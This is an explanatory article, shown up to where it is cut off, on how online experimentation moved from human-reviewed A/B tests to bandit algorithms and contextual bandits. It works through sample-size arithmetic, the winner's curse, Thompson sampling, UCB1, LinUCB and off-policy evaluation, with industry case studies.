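# From human-reviewed A/B tests to bandits and automated online optimization

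## What does a person decide in an ordinary A/B test?

An A/B test randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares a metric across the versions. Internet companies use these tests, also called online controlled experiments, to decide which product changes to keep. In *A/B Testing*, Quin, Weyns and colleagues (2023) reviewed 141 studies and found that companies most often tested algorithms, such as those that rank search results, followed by visual elements and workflows.

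Companies test because their staff are poor at predicting what will work. *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that only about a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the metric they were meant to improve. The share is lower in products that engineers have tuned for years.

In an ordinary A/B test, people propose a change, read the result and decide whether to give the change to all users. Bandit algorithms, which shift traffic among versions as results arrive, have taken over parts of that work, as have automatic tuning, models retrained on data from live users and, most recently, agents built on language models.

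### From hypothesis to launch review

Suppose 5.0% of visitors to an online shop buy something. A member of the product team suspects that some visitors leave because the delivery charge first appears on the last page of the checkout, and proposes showing it next to the price. The hypothesis is that this will raise conversion, the share of visitors who buy, to 5.5%. The existing page is the control and the new page is the treatment. Each is called a variant, or an arm in the bandit literature.

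Software then assigns visitors to the two pages at random. It usually computes a number called a hash from the visitor's identifier and the name of the test. The hash looks random but is always the same for the same input. Visitors with low numbers see one page, and those with high numbers see the other. Large companies run hundreds or thousands of tests at once. At that scale, according to Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022) in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*, a returning visitor has to get the same version as before, and assignment in one test has to be independent of assignment in every other. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the page. Both pages run over the same days with a fixed split of visitors, because buying habits change with the weekday and the season.

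Before the test starts, the team chooses the metric it will use to judge the result. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend a single "overall evaluation criterion" that builds in the trade-offs among the company's aims and can be measured in about two weeks. It is hard to find a short-term metric that predicts long-term success. They consider profit a bad choice because a shop can increase it for two weeks by raising prices. For a search engine, they also advise against counting queries, because people search more when the results get worse. They prefer sessions per user, which rises when people come back.

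The team also chooses guardrail metrics, which a change must not worsen beyond a set limit even if it improves the main metric. The shop might use page-loading time and the share of orders that customers return. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which the team added links to advertisements. Revenue per user went up, but user engagement and loading time got worse, probably because the links took up space on the page. The team made room by showing fewer advertisements per query. The revised version still earned tens of millions of dollars more a year, and its effect on users was neutral.

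A change that crosses a guardrail is not always rejected. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents develop and test changes to a recommender. If a change breaches a guardrail, the system sends it to people for review, and it can still go ahead as an exception if its gain is large enough. The guardrail therefore determines when someone has to judge a trade-off.

Next comes the number of visitors. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give the usual rule and its derivation. Let σ² be the variance of the metric, δ the smallest difference worth detecting and n the number of users in each variant. The observed difference between two equal groups has a standard error of σ√(2/n). By convention, analysts declare a difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen only 5% of the time (counting both directions) if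 the variants were equal. They also want an 80% chance of finding a true difference of δ, which puts δ another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. So δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, and solving for n gives 15.68σ²/δ², which practitioners round up:

n = 16σ²/δ²

For an outcome that either happens or does not, such as a purchase, the variance is p(1−p), where p is the conversion rate. With p = 0.05 and a difference d = 0.005, the rule becomes 16p(1−p)/d² = 16 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.005², or 30,400 users per variant. A shop with 4,000 visitors a day would need a little over two weeks to fill both variants. If either page is better by half a percentage point, the 30,400 people who see the worse page make about 152 fewer purchases than they would have made on the better one.

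Detecting a smaller difference means losing many more purchases during the test. To detect a rise from 5.0% to 5.1%, the shop would need 760,000 users per variant, and it would lose about 760 purchases by showing one of the two groups the worse page. The loss per visitor is a fifth as large, but the test needs 25 times as many visitors.

Suppose that by the end of the test, 1,520 visitors (5.00%) have bought on the old page and 1,660 (5.46%) on the new one. The difference is about 2.5 standard errors, and the p-value is about 0.01. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the change had no effect. Kohavi and colleagues found books and documentation for commercial testing software that confused it with the probability that the change had no effect.

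The chance that a significant result is false depends on how often ideas succeed. If 100 of 1,000 ideas truly help, a test with 80% power finds 80 of them. About 22 of the other 900, or 2.5%, will look significantly better by luck even though they do nothing. So roughly 22 of 102 apparent winners, or 22%, are false. Kohavi and colleagues report success rates of 33% across Microsoft, about 10% at Booking.com and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. The corresponding risk of a false winner ranges from 5.9% at Microsoft to 26.4% for Airbnb search. They treat these as ballpark figures, since companies count success differently and nobody knows the true rates.

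Small tests are far less reliable. One published test claimed a 337% rise in conversion, with a p-value of 0.009, from 3 conversions among 82 visitors in one group and 12 among 75 in the other. Kohavi and colleagues estimated that the test had about 3% power to detect a 10% rise. They put the risk that its result was false at 63%, even assuming the most favourable success rate in their list. They also distrusted the result because none of the tens of thousands of tests they had seen showed a gain anywhere near that size.

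The last step is the launch review, where people read the results and decide whether the change goes to all users. *The Launch Review*, a practitioners' guide for search teams, describes a meeting of the experiment's owner, a product manager, engineers and data scientists. They discuss a document prepared beforehand that contains the hypothesis, the success criteria set before the test, the results and any user feedback. The group can ship the change, drop it or collect more data. *Democratizing Experimentation*, an account of such reviews by the testing vendor Statsig, recommends reviewers who are not attached to the idea and who ask whether anyone can explain why the metric moved and whether the owner has reported the bad results along with the good.

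Many results are mixed, with one metric up and another down. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* says that decisions then tend to become ad hoc and vary between teams. Spotify addresses this with a decision rule that maps the results for all the metrics to a recommendation to ship or not.

Companies also make the decision in stages, so that a harmful change reaches few people. Square's *Lessons Learned From Running Web Experiments* describes a staged plan for a page redesign. The redesign first goes to 5% of visitors, and advances only if the guardrail metrics stay within 5% of their old values and no bugs appear. It then goes to 20% of visitors, where the main metric must be flat or rising. At 50%, the team looks for a significant gain, and after that everyone gets the winning version.

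### The winner's curse

Even a well-run test gives a biased forecast when people use it to pick a winner. Suppose the shop tries ten new pages, each on 30,400 visitors, and all ten have the same true conversion rate as the old page, 5.0%. Each measured rate will differ from the true rate by chance, with a standard error of about 0.125 percentage points. The highest of ten such measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the shop would expect the winning page to convert at about 5.19%, when it would actually do no better than the old one. With a hundred pages, the shop would expect about 5.31%.

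This is the winner's curse. The variant with the highest estimate is usually both good and lucky, and the luck does not carry over after launch. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) state in *Valuing Winners* that the expected value of the highest estimate is at least as large as the highest true value, even when each estimate is unbiased.

A significance threshold has the same effect even when only one variant is tested. Suppose a new page has a true effect of 0.2 points. In a test of the size above, the measured effect must exceed about 0.35 points to count as significant, which happens in about one run in five. Those significant runs show an average gain of about 0.45 points, more than twice the true effect. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this bias grows with noisier measurements and higher thresholds, and shrinks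 as the true effect gets larger.

Mudd and colleagues at Meta correct for it by pulling each estimate towards zero, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. In the simplest form of this method, if the true effects of past changes vary about as much as the measurement error, the analyst halves the observed effect. Their own version shrinks very large effects less, to preserve real breakthroughs. They checked it on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on fresh samples. The correction reduced the average gap between the first estimate and the repeat by about 21%. The repeats are noisy too, so no correction could have closed the gap entirely.

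How much the bias matters depends on how people use the estimate. If ten pages are equally good and cost nothing to run, choosing the one that scored highest by luck does no harm. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, the raw estimates were the best guide to which variant to pick. The bias does harm when someone has to decide whether the gain justifies the cost of a change, or adds up the gains from a year of launches to see what a team has achieved. But correcting for the bias can make an estimate so uncertain that a manager can no longer tell whether the new version beats the old one.

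### Five decisions

People make five separable decisions in the course of such a test. In the case of the shop they are these:

- What to measure. The team chose conversion as the main metric, and loading time and returned orders as guardrails.
- Which variants exist. Somebody thought of moving the delivery charge, and a designer drew the page.
- Who sees which variant. The team chose which visitors would enter the test and split them in half, then left each person's assignment to chance.
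- Whether to believe the result. An analyst asked whether the test was large enough, whether the gain was plausible and how much of it was luck.
- Whether to ship. The launch review weighed the gain against the guardrails, the cost of maintaining the new page and the company's other plans.

Published studies describe people doing all five. Of the 141 studies that Quin and colleagues reviewed, 67 mention people designing or tuning the variants, 48 setting the goal or hypothesis, 51 choosing the population, and 17 checking the finished result or analysing it further. The most common use of the result was to select a feature, in 71 studies, while only four used it to start another test. These counts include only what the papers reported, so they probably understate routine work such as checking. Quin and colleagues ran their search in October 2022, before language-model agents were involved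 in the process.

Deciding whether to believe a result is separate from deciding whether to ship the change. The Bing team had no reason to doubt that its first version raised revenue, but it changed the design because of the effect on users. A company may also ship a change on weak evidence if the change costs little and does no harm. The later sections describe which of the five decisions each method of automation passes to a machine.

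### Why companies looked for alternatives

Two complaints about this procedure led people to look for alternatives. The first is that the test keeps sending users to an inferior variant until it ends, even when the early results already favour the other. In the example, this loses about 152 purchases. Bandit researchers call this kind of loss regret.

The complaint is fairly weak for a lasting change. At 4,000 visitors a day, a page that converts half a percentage point better brings in 20 extra purchases daily and makes up the loss about eight days after launch. The complaint is much stronger when the choice matters only briefly. If people read a news headline for only one day, a two-week test ends too late to be useful. The loss also rises with the number of variants, since a test that splits traffic evenly among ten pages sends nine in ten visitors to a page that isn't the best one.

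The other complaint is that reviewers cannot keep up with the number of possible changes. Larger companies start more than 100 new experimental treatments every business day, according to Kohavi and colleagues. If four people spent half an hour on each, the reviews would take more than 200 working hours a day. A big company could staff that, but the tests people run are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Ten headlines, five pictures and four button labels make 200 versions of a page. At 30,400 visitors for each version, the shop would need about 6 million visitors, or more than four years of traffic.

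The number grows again if different users should see different versions. A policy is a rule that maps what is known about a user to the option shown. With 200 versions and two kinds of visitor, new and returning, there are 40,000 policies. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, point out that the data an A/B test needs grows in proportion to the number of policies compared, and that each policy has to run live. In their method, the data requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so a billion policies need about as much data as 21 A/B tests. They built a rival system at Microsoft and had an interest in the contrast, but the arithmetic is sound. People in a launch review could not read a billion results, so a company that searches on that scale has to let an algorithm choose among them.

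## How does a bandit algorithm replace the decision to ship?

A bandit algorithm changes the split of traffic while a test is still running. It sends more visitors to variants with good results, and may eventually send nearly all of them to one variant. The name comes from slot machines, which gamblers nicknamed one-armed bandits. A gambler wants to win as much as possible from a row of machines with different, unknown odds. Playing the machine with the best record (exploitation) earns the most if the record is right. Playing another (exploration) may cost money now but could reveal a better machine.

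*Multi-armed bandit experiments in the online service economy* (Scott, 2014) traces the bandit problem to William Thompson's work in 1933, though many writers credit Herbert Robbins, who wrote about it in 1952. The paper also repeats the statistician Peter Whittle's joke about how the problem wore out Allied analysts during the Second World War.

### Regret

Researchers judge bandit algorithms by their regret, the reward lost by not having shown the best variant from the start. Let μ* be the average reward per visitor from the best variant, μₐ the average reward from variant a, and nₐ the number of visitors who saw variant a. Then:

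regret = Σₐ nₐ(μ* − μₐ)

In the shop's A/B test, the regret was the 152 purchases lost by showing half the visitors the worse page. Analysts can't observe regret directly in a live product because they don't know the true rates, so they measure it in simulations or estimate it from the data.

Regret measures only lost reward, regardless of how much we learn about each variant. An A/B test measures a losing variant as precisely as a winning one, but Scott (2010), in *A modern Bayesian look at the multi-armed bandit*, argues that a bandit should learn just enough about a poor variant to know that it is poor, since sending it more visitors would be a waste.

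### Three ways to split the traffic

A "greedy" rule, which shows every new visitor the variant with the highest conversion rate so far, does badly because a good variant with an unlucky start may never be shown again.

Epsilon-greedy picks a variant at random with a small probability ε and otherwise shows the current leader. Chartbeat's *Thompson Sampling Methodology*, a guide to headline testing, uses an ε of 10% as an example. With two variants, half of those random picks fall on the worse one, so 5% of visitors keep seeing it however strong the evidence becomes. At the shop, that would be 200 visitors and one lost purchase a day. Engineers can avoid this by reducing ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer showed in 2002 that, with a suitable schedule, the chance of showing a worse variant to visitor number t falls in proportion to 1/t.

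The same 2002 paper introduced UCB1, which explores without any randomness. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". The algorithm shows each variant once, then gives each a score and shows the next visitor the variant with the highest:

score of a = average reward of a + √(2 ln t / nₐ)

Here t is the total number of visitors so far. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as more people see a variant and slowly grows while visitors are sent to other variants. Suppose variant A has 50 conversions from 1,000 visitors and variant B has 60 from 1,000. Both have a bonus of about 0.123, so their scores are 0.173 and 0.183, and the next visitor sees B. If B keeps converting at 6%, its bonus falls until, after about 180 more visitors, A has the higher score and is shown again. The bonus is more than twice the conversion rate because the formula has to work for any reward between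 0 and 1. UCB1 therefore explores for a long time when the events are rare, as purchases are.

Thompson sampling, the method from 1933, shows each variant with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the data so far. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution for each variant's conversion rate. For each visitor, it draws a random number from each distribution, shows the variant with the highest draw, and updates that variant's distribution with the result. A variant that few people have seen has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is shown. Scott compares a variant that succeeded 20 times in 50 tries with one that succeeded twice in three. The first still has about an 18% chance of being better. If the second had succeeded 20 times in 30, the same success rate, that chance would be 0.8%.

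Random choice also helps when results arrive late. Many companies update the algorithm only once an hour or once a day. Until the next update, UCB1 would send every visitor to the same variant, which is risky because that variant may not be the best. Thompson sampling spreads visitors across the variants in proportion to each one's probability of being the best.

### What the logarithmic bound promises

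In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how low regret can go in the long run. Any algorithm that performs well whatever the true rates are must show a worse variant to roughly this many of the first t visitors:

ln t / K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data from the worse variant can be told apart from data from the best one. For the shop's two pages, at 5.0% and 5.5%, K is about 0.00025, so the worse page must go to about 4,000 × ln t visitors. Each tenfold increase in traffic adds 2.3 to ln t, which sends about 9,300 more visitors to the worse page and loses about 46 more purchases, whether traffic grows from one million visitors to ten million or from ten million to a hundred million.

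Epsilon-greedy with a fixed ε does much worse over such long periods, because ten times the traffic means ten times the regret. A single A/B test also does much worse, because a test with 80% power has a 20% chance of missing the better page, and the shop may then keep the worse one for years.

UCB1 achieves logarithmic regret, and Kaufmann, Korda and Munos proved in 2012 that Thompson sampling reaches the Lai and Robbins limit when the reward is a simple yes or no. But the limit describes only the long run and isn't useful for a test the size of the shop's A/B test. With 60,800 visitors, the formula gives about 44,000 people sent to the worse page, more than in an equal split. The proofs also assume that conversion rates stay constant and that each result arrives before the next visitor. *Practical Bandits* (van den Akker, Jeunen and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial by researchers at five internet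 companies, warns that real applications rarely meet these conditions.

### One update of Thompson sampling

In the earlier example, variants A and B had 50 and 60 conversions from 1,000 visitors each. Before the test, the algorithm treats every conversion rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. This is a uniform prior, which is the same as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1. For each variant, the algorithm updates the prior by adding the number of conversions to the first parameter and the number of non-converting visitors to the second. The result is beta(51, 951) for A and beta(61, 941) for B.

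These distributions have means of about 5.1% and 6.1%. The difference between the two rates has a mean of 1.0 percentage points and a slightly larger standard deviation. There is a probability of about 0.84 that B's rate is higher than A's, so B gets about 84% of the next visitors.

A conventional two-sided test on the same data gives a p-value of about 0.33. Launch reviewers would call this inconclusive and either keep the old page or collect more data. The algorithm has already given B five times as much traffic as A.

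The algorithm and the test draw on the same evidence. With a uniform prior and samples of this size, the probability that B is better is close to one minus half the p-value, which here is also about 0.84. But the significance test requires strong evidence before anything changes, whereas Thompson sampling shifts the traffic a little in response to any evidence.

A mistake is also easier to reverse. Suppose that 160 of the next 1,000 visitors see A and 840 see B, and both groups convert at 5%. The probability that B is better falls to about 73%, and B's share of traffic falls with it. The algorithm can raise or lower that share without anyone holding a meeting.

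The 84% depends on the prior. A uniform prior treats conversion rates of 6% and 60% as equally plausible. If the shop knew from past tests that similar changes typically move conversion by about 0.2 points in either direction, the same data would give B only about a 57% chance of being better. Yelp's *Lessons from A/B Testing on Bandit Subjects* (2022) describes using the prior to include such knowledge. Whoever sets the prior therefore has some influence on how quickly traffic moves.

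### Are bandits faster than A/B tests?

In a 2010 paper, Steven Scott of Google simulated Thompson sampling in 100 experiments with ten variants each, updating each variant's share of traffic after about every 1,000 visitors. Splitting traffic equally lost more than ten times as many conversions. Scott also compared Thompson sampling with the Gittins index, a method that is optimal under certain conditions but hard to compute. Under those conditions, Thompson sampling earned somewhat less but identified the best variant more often.

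Google soon offered the method to ordinary website owners. Its Website Optimizer, launched in 2006, later became Content Experiments within Google Analytics, according to Louder's *Sunsetting Google Optimize* (2023). Scott explained in a help article (Google, 2013) that the software adjusted traffic twice a day. By default, it ran each test for at least two weeks and declared a winner once a variant had a 95% chance of beating the original. It also stopped a test when there was at least a 95% chance that switching from the leader to another variant would raise the conversion rate by less than 1%. This second rule kept tests from running indefinitely when two variants were equally good.

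The article reports large savings in time and conversions, all from simulations. In one, a site has 100 visits a day, an old page that converts at 4% and a new one that converts at 5%. A fixed test with a 95% chance of detecting the difference would take 223 days. Over 500 simulated runs, the bandit finished an average of 175 days sooner and saved an average of 97.5 conversions. It chose the better page in 96.4% of runs. With six variants, the bandit took 88 days on average, compared with 919 for a fixed test.

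Most of the saving in the two-page case comes from stopping early and accepting weaker evidence. The bandit took about 48 days on average. If the site had split its traffic equally for 48 days and picked the page with the higher rate, it would have been right about 95% of the time. It would have lost about 24 conversions, compared with 112 in the fixed test and 14 with the bandit. So about 88 of the 97.5 conversions saved come from stopping early, and only about 10 come from moving traffic.

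Testing companies can disagree about whether bandits are faster than A/B tests because they compare different times. Google compared the time needed to make a good choice. Optimizely's *Maximize lift with multi-armed bandit optimizations* compares the time needed to prove that a choice is good, and it says bandits generally take longer to find winners and losers because fixed traffic shares are the best way to reach statistical significance.

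Scott defends the weaker standard on economic grounds. A factory that adopts a new process because of a false result pays for new equipment and gains nothing. A website that switches to a page no better than the old one loses almost nothing, while a website that fails to switch to a better page loses sales every day. He would therefore keep traditional experiments for important strategic decisions. The argument works well for the wording of a button but less well for a new checkout system, which engineers have to maintain and which may affect returns, complaints or loading times that the reward does not include. Google's simulations also always included a better page, so they do not show how often the software would declare a winner when all the pages were equally good.

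### Headlines

News sites were an obvious place to use bandits because a headline matters for only a few hours. The Washington Post unveiled a tool called Bandito in February 2016 (Kaufman, 2016, *Washington Post Introduces In-House Tool to Optimize Content*). According to Nieman Lab, editors entered alternative headlines and images, and the software automatically put the version readers seemed to prefer on the site.

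Arc XP's documentation, *Getting Started with Content Testing and Bandito*, describes a method similar to UCB1. For each headline, Bandito adds the click rate to a score for uncertainty and shows the headline with the highest total. If an editor adds a new headline halfway through a test, Bandito shows it to readers right away because its uncertainty score is high. Every 20 seconds, the software checks whether the leading headline is significantly ahead. If it stays ahead for more than five minutes and every headline has at least 50 clicks, Bandito declares it the winner.

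*A Batched Multi-Armed Bandit Approach to News Headline Testing* (2019) tested the idea for Yahoo's front page. Yahoo's existing rule split traffic equally for one hour and then gave everyone the leading headline. In simulations based on real click rates, Thompson sampling produced 3.69% more clicks than this rule. The gain is modest partly because the existing rule was already automatic and fast. It might have been quite different in a comparison with editors who pick one headline and never test it.

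BuzzFeed moved in the other direction, from a bandit to a Bayesian A/B test for choosing headlines, according to slides from the company. The time needed to settle on a headline fell from a day to an hour and a half. BuzzFeed needed to settle early because a post on a social network keeps the headline it had when someone shared it. It expected the bandit to do better on its own site, where the headline could keep changing.

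### Many layouts at Amazon

A page with several changeable parts has far more versions than a headline test. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes a live experiment on a message promoting an Amazon service. The message had a title, an image, a list of bullet points and two buttons. The image came in three versions and each other part in two, which gave 48 layouts.

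An ordinary bandit treats the 48 layouts as unrelated variants, so it can't use the results from one to estimate how well another will do. Hill and colleagues gave each part its own effect and each pair of parts a joint effect, in case a certain image worked well with a certain title. In its simplest form, this model has 21 unknown numbers instead of 48. The algorithm used Thompson sampling to draw values for these effects. It then searched for a good layout by improving one part at a time, starting from several random layouts to reduce the chance of getting stuck on a mediocre one.

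The team divided traffic equally among three algorithms for 12 days, with tens of thousands of views a day for each. The algorithm that chose each part independently settled on a layout in three days, and the one that accounted for joint effects settled on the same layout in nine. The ordinary bandit with 48 variants had barely begun to favour any layout by the end.

The winning layout had a conversion rate 21% above the median layout and 44% above the worst. Hill and colleagues did not compare it with an older message, so the 21% is not Amazon's gain from replacing one. The winner also had the highest rate of 48 layouts, so the winner's curse probably inflates the 21% somewhat.

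They estimated that a fixed test of all 48 layouts would take 66 days to detect a 5% difference. But a fixed test can also pool data across layouts. Each version of the title appears in 24 of them, so if the parts do not affect one another, testing the title alone takes about a 24th of the time, or three days. Much of the speed came from assuming that layouts with common parts perform similarly. Moving the traffic was not enough on its own, since the ordinary bandit made slow progress. The joint effects of the parts were not statistically significant in this experiment, but they were in a follow-up on mobile phones, so ignoring them would have been a risk.

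### From single projects to company platforms

Over the next few years, companies made bandits part of their general testing systems. Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer, announced such a change in *Multi-Armed Bandits and the Stitch Fix Experimentation Platform* (Amadio, 2020). By 2022, Yelp was running many bandits to choose web content, advertising formats, and the channel and timing of messages to users and business owners.

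The delivery company DoorDash also started with a single-purpose bandit and later presented a general platform. *Using a Multi-Armed Bandit with Thompson Sampling to Identify Responsive Dashers* (Sharma, 2022) describes a bandit that chose which couriers to message when orders outnumbered them. *Accelerating experimentation at DoorDash with a multi-armed bandit platform* (Huang and Weinstein, December 2025) describes the general platform. Teams define the variants and the reward, and the software recalculates the traffic split, typically once a day, using Thompson sampling.

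DoorDash wanted to send fewer users to losing variants and to test long lists of ideas faster, such as possible settings for a machine-learning model. Huang and Weinstein describe several problems with the new platform but do not report how much it has gained. People may see a different version each time they return. Teams that want to adjust a continuous setting have to guess a few values to try, and the algorithm does not use the results for one value to estimate the results for nearby ones. The company also had to change its algorithm to compare each variant with a control over the same period, because shifting traffic had biased the earlier results.

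### Where bandits fit

Bandits work best when a choice is short-lived, the variants take little work to make and maintain, and the reward arrives quickly. Headlines meet all three conditions. A new headline takes a minute to write and needs no maintenance. Readers click within seconds, so the algorithm can correct a bad choice the same morning.

A change to a subscription service may meet none of these conditions. If the reward is renewal after a month, an algorithm that updates every day has nothing to learn from for the first month. If the change will stay in place for years, the purchases lost during an A/B test matter little, as the shop's eight-day recovery showed. The company may care more about the size of the gain, because it has to decide whether the change is worth its cost. A bandit estimates that gain poorly because it collects little data on the losing variants. Changing the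 split can also bias comparisons, as The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) warns. The algorithms described here also look for one variant to show everyone, even when users would prefer different ones.

### Which decisions have moved

People still make two of the five decisions in an A/B test before a bandit starts. They think of the variants and choose what to measure. Choosing the metric becomes harder because the algorithm needs a single reward. In a launch review, the Bing team could look at higher revenue alongside lower engagement and then redesign the page. A team using a bandit has to decide in advance how much engagement a dollar of revenue is worth, or leave engagement out.

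The algorithm takes over deciding who sees which variant. Nobody has to decide separately whether to believe the result, since the strength of the evidence directly sets each variant's share of traffic. Optimizely does not show statistical significance for bandits. Amplitude's *Multi-armed bandit experiments* says that the company's software also leaves out its usual display of data-quality checks, because most of them don't apply when the split keeps changing.

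A bandit algorithm replaces the decision to ship with repeated adjustments to each version's share of traffic. In an A/B test, B has half the traffic until people review the results and decide to give it the rest. With Thompson sampling, B might have 84% today, 73% tomorrow and 99% next month without anyone deciding to launch it. Some companies keep a formal step at the end. DoorDash suggests using a bandit to reduce a long list of ideas to a few and then testing those separately, which leaves the launch decision with people. Bandito lets an editor make the winning headline the new default, though nearly all readers will see that headline even if the editor does nothing.

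## How does a contextual bandit choose a version for each user?

Suppose the shop has two pages. One explains how ordering and returns work, and the other goes straight to the products. New visitors convert at 6% on the explanatory page and 4% on the product page. Returning visitors convert at 6% and 8%. If half the visitors are new, each page converts at 6% overall, so an A/B test would show no difference and an ordinary bandit would have no basis for favouring either page. But if the shop showed new visitors the explanatory page and returning visitors the product page, 7% of all visitors would buy.

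A contextual bandit is an algorithm that learns such a rule from results. The context is what the company knows about the visitor and the situation, such as the device, the time of day and past purchases. The action is the option the software shows. The reward is the number it records afterwards, such as 1 for a purchase and 0 for none. A policy maps each context to an action. For each visitor, the algorithm reads the context, chooses an action, records the reward and adjusts the policy. It gets no data on what the same visitor would have done on the other page.

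### LinUCB

The shop could run a separate bandit for each kind of visitor if there were only two kinds, but twenty yes-or-no facts about each visitor make more than a million kinds, and most of them would have too few visitors to learn from. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proposed LinUCB, an algorithm that avoids this problem by assuming that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the visitor's features. A result from one visitor then improves the predictions for others who share some of those features.

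Let x be the list of numbers that describes a visitor. For each option a, the algorithm keeps a list of weights θₐ and calculates:

score of a = x·θₐ + α√(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

The first term is the predicted reward, and the second is a bonus for uncertainty, as in UCB1. Aₐ is a matrix that summarises the features of the visitors who have already seen option a. The bonus is large for a visitor unlike any of them and shrinks as more similar visitors see the option. The constant α sets how much the algorithm explores.

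For each visitor, LinUCB takes these steps:

1. Read the visitor's features and the list of available options.
2. Calculate the score of each option and show the one with the highest.
3. Observe the reward r. Add xxᵀ to Aₐ and rx to a second record, bₐ, for the option shown.
4. Recalculate that option's weights as θₐ = Aₐ⁻¹bₐ.

Aₐ starts as the identity matrix and bₐ as a list of zeros. These starting values make the fit a ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weights near zero until there is enough data.

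If a news site records only whether a reader is under 40, the prediction for younger readers is the number of clicks from them divided by n + 1, where n is the number of them who have seen the article. The bonus is α/√(n + 1). With α at 0.3, a politics article with 20 clicks from 399 younger readers scores 0.050 + 0.015 = 0.065, and a sports article with 4 clicks from 99 scores 0.040 + 0.030 = 0.070, so the next younger reader sees the sports article. An older reader may see the politics article at the same moment, because the scores for older readers depend on older readers' views and clicks.

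### The Yahoo front page

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the main panel of Yahoo's front page, which featured one article from a pool that human editors selected. They compared eight algorithms offline, using recorded page views from May 2009 for which Yahoo had picked the featured article at random. They tuned the algorithms on 4.7 million views from one day and compared them on about 36 million from a later week.

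Their method, now known as replay, goes through the log one view at a time. If the algorithm chooses the article that the reader actually saw, the researchers keep the view and let the algorithm learn from the result. Otherwise they discard it. With 20 articles in the pool, they keep about one view in 20. Because Yahoo picked the articles at random, the remaining views are a fair sample of what would have happened if the algorithm had run live.

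The researchers described each reader with six numbers. Five measured how well the reader fitted each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant. They built the groups from more than 1,000 facts about readers' age, sex, location and past activity on Yahoo.

An epsilon-greedy bandit that ignored these features got 1.596 times as many clicks as random choice. LinUCB got 1.795 times as many, or 12.5% more than the epsilon-greedy bandit. A rule that knew every article's overall click rate in advance, but showed all readers the same article, would have got 1.615 times as many. The epsilon-greedy bandit was therefore within about 1% of the best result possible without personalisation.

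Running a separate UCB bandit in each of the five groups is a cruder form of personalisation, but it did almost as well, with 11.6% more clicks than epsilon-greedy. Most of the gain therefore came from dividing readers into groups. The linear model helped more when data was scarce. With only 1% of the data to learn from, a version of LinUCB that shared some weights across articles got 20.1% more clicks than epsilon-greedy, compared with 13.3% more for the separate bandits.

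### Estimating the value of a policy from a log

Replay discards most of the log, and its simplest form requires every option to have the same chance of appearing. Inverse propensity scoring removes that requirement. It is the basic method of off-policy evaluation, which uses logged data to estimate how a policy would have performed, without running the policy. An option's propensity is the probability of showing it.

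For each visit, the software logs the context x, the action a, the reward r and the probability p with which it chose that action. To evaluate a new policy π, an analyst takes the visits in which π would have made the same choice, divides each reward by p, and divides the total by the number of all visits, N:

estimated value of π = (1/N) Σ r/p, summed over visits where π(x) = a

To see why this works, suppose a visitor would give a reward of r for the option that π would show. If the software showed that option, which it did with probability p, the visit adds r/p to the sum. Otherwise, the visit adds nothing. On average, it adds p × r/p = r, the reward π would have earned.

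Suppose the news site shows the politics article with probability 0.9 and the sports article with probability 0.1, whoever the reader is. An editor wonders about showing sports to younger readers and politics to older ones. The log has five visits:

| Visit | Reader | Article shown | Probability | Clicks | New policy's choice | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Younger | Politics | 0.9 | 1 | Sports | 0 |
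| 2 | Older | Politics | 0.9 | 1 | Politics | 1.11 |
| 3 | Younger | Sports | 0.1 | 1 | Sports | 10 |
| 4 | Older | Politics | 0.9 | 0 | Politics | 0 |
| 5 | Younger | Politics | 0.9 | 0 | Sports | 0 |

The click in visit 3 counts ten times because only one younger reader in ten sees the sports article, so that reader represents all ten. The total is 11.11, and dividing by five gives 2.22 clicks per reader, which is impossible because each reader can click only once. If the reader in visit 3 had not clicked, the estimate would have been 0.22. The method is right on average, but a single rare event can change the estimate greatly when the log is small.

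Analysts can make the estimate more stable in several ways. They can cap the number of times a click counts. They can divide by the total of the weights instead of the number of visits, which here gives 11.11/12.22, or 0.91. They can also start from a statistical model's predictions and use the weighted log to correct the model's errors, a method called doubly robust estimation.

Relying on the model alone is risky. Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026), in *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, checked this on logs from the Japanese fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, where they knew the true click rate of the policy under test. The model's 95% confidence interval missed the true rate, while the intervals from inverse propensity scoring, which were about 20 times wider, contained it.

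The software has to log the probability when it makes the choice. If it logged 0.5 for visit 3, the click would count twice instead of ten times. Engineers may be unable to work out the correct probability later, because the policy may have changed many times since. Van den Akker and colleagues warn that companies sometimes lack reliable probabilities and have to approximate them.

No correction can help with an option that the software never shows. If younger readers never saw the sports article, the log would be consistent with any click rate from 0 to 100% for them. The formula would add nothing for those readers, as if none of them would have clicked. Collecting more visits under the same policy would not help.

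Ordinary A/B tests also produce usable logs, because the company knows the probability of each assignment. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using these logs to judge, before deployment, whether a contextual bandit would do better. In the shop example, an analyst could use logs from the A/B test that found no difference between the two pages to estimate that the personalised policy would convert at 7%.

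### Microsoft's Decision Service

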